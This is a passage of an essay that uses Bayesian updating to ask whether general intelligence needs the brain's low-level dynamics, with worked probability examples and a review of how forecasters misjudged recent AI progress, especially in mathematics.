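|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 30% |

In the last row, the achievement is equally likely either way, so it provides no evidence. Chirimuuta is close to this position, since she allows that artificial networks may have an alien form of intelligence. Heninger expected machines to have trouble with creativity that adds new options, so a new algorithm for a famous problem should count more against his view. It would be unfair to use 5% for someone who never made such a prediction, or for someone who did make one to switch to 60% afterwards.

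An achievement may also arrive much sooner than anyone expected. If that makes both probabilities ten times smaller, a is 0.5% and b is 6%, but the posterior is still about 3% because the update depends only on their ratio. A result that surprises everyone equally shows that people misjudged the speed of progress, but it is little evidence about whether general intelligence needs the brain's low-level dynamics.

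A second achievement of the same kind is weaker evidence than the first. Once a machine has proved one major theorem, a second proof is much less surprising, whether or not the brain's low-level dynamics are necessary. Treating the second proof as independent evidence of the same strength would lower the probability that the dynamics are necessary too far, from 3% to about 0.3%. Success at a very different kind of task, such as running a laboratory for a year, would be better evidence.

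### How forecasters did

The record of recent forecasts gives some idea of how reliable claims about AI's near-term limits are. In October 2026 Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

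The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. OpenAI published its computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

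Some forecasts instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by this point.

This record should make people cautious about predicting that AI won't do something soon, but it is only indirect evidence about biology. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because he wasn't sure the faster progress since 2024 would last, not because he thought machines lacked something neurons have. Many of the predictions also concerned tests with clear scores, so a biological limit that mainly affected abilities without clear scores, such as choosing worthwhile goals, could have gone unnoticed.

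### What should raise the probability of a biological limit

Suppose a forecaster has lowered their probability of a biological limit to 3%. It should rise again if many different designs remain stuck on an ability that someone named in advance, while computing, data and investment keep growing. If such a plateau were 80% likely with a biological limit and 20% likely without one, the probability would rise to about 11%. A slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or money would hardly count as evidence, because it would be about equally likely either way.

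Evidence that a particular feature of neurons removed the plateau would matter more. If programmers added the feature in software and the machine improved at an affordable cost, the probability of a limit on digital AI should fall. It should rise if living tissue or an analog device gained the ability while digital versions of the same mechanism kept failing, or needed rapidly growing amounts of computation as the tasks became harder. If that result were ten times as likely with a limit as without one, it would raise the forecaster's probability from 12% to nearly 60%.

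A proof could have a similar effect if it covered a task that people perform, at realistic sizes, and allowed for approximate answers and built-in biases. Failures of brain emulation should mostly change estimates of the cost of copying a brain. Those estimates should rise if simplified neurons kept failing when researchers put them into working circuits, even if digital systems that don't copy the brain kept improving.
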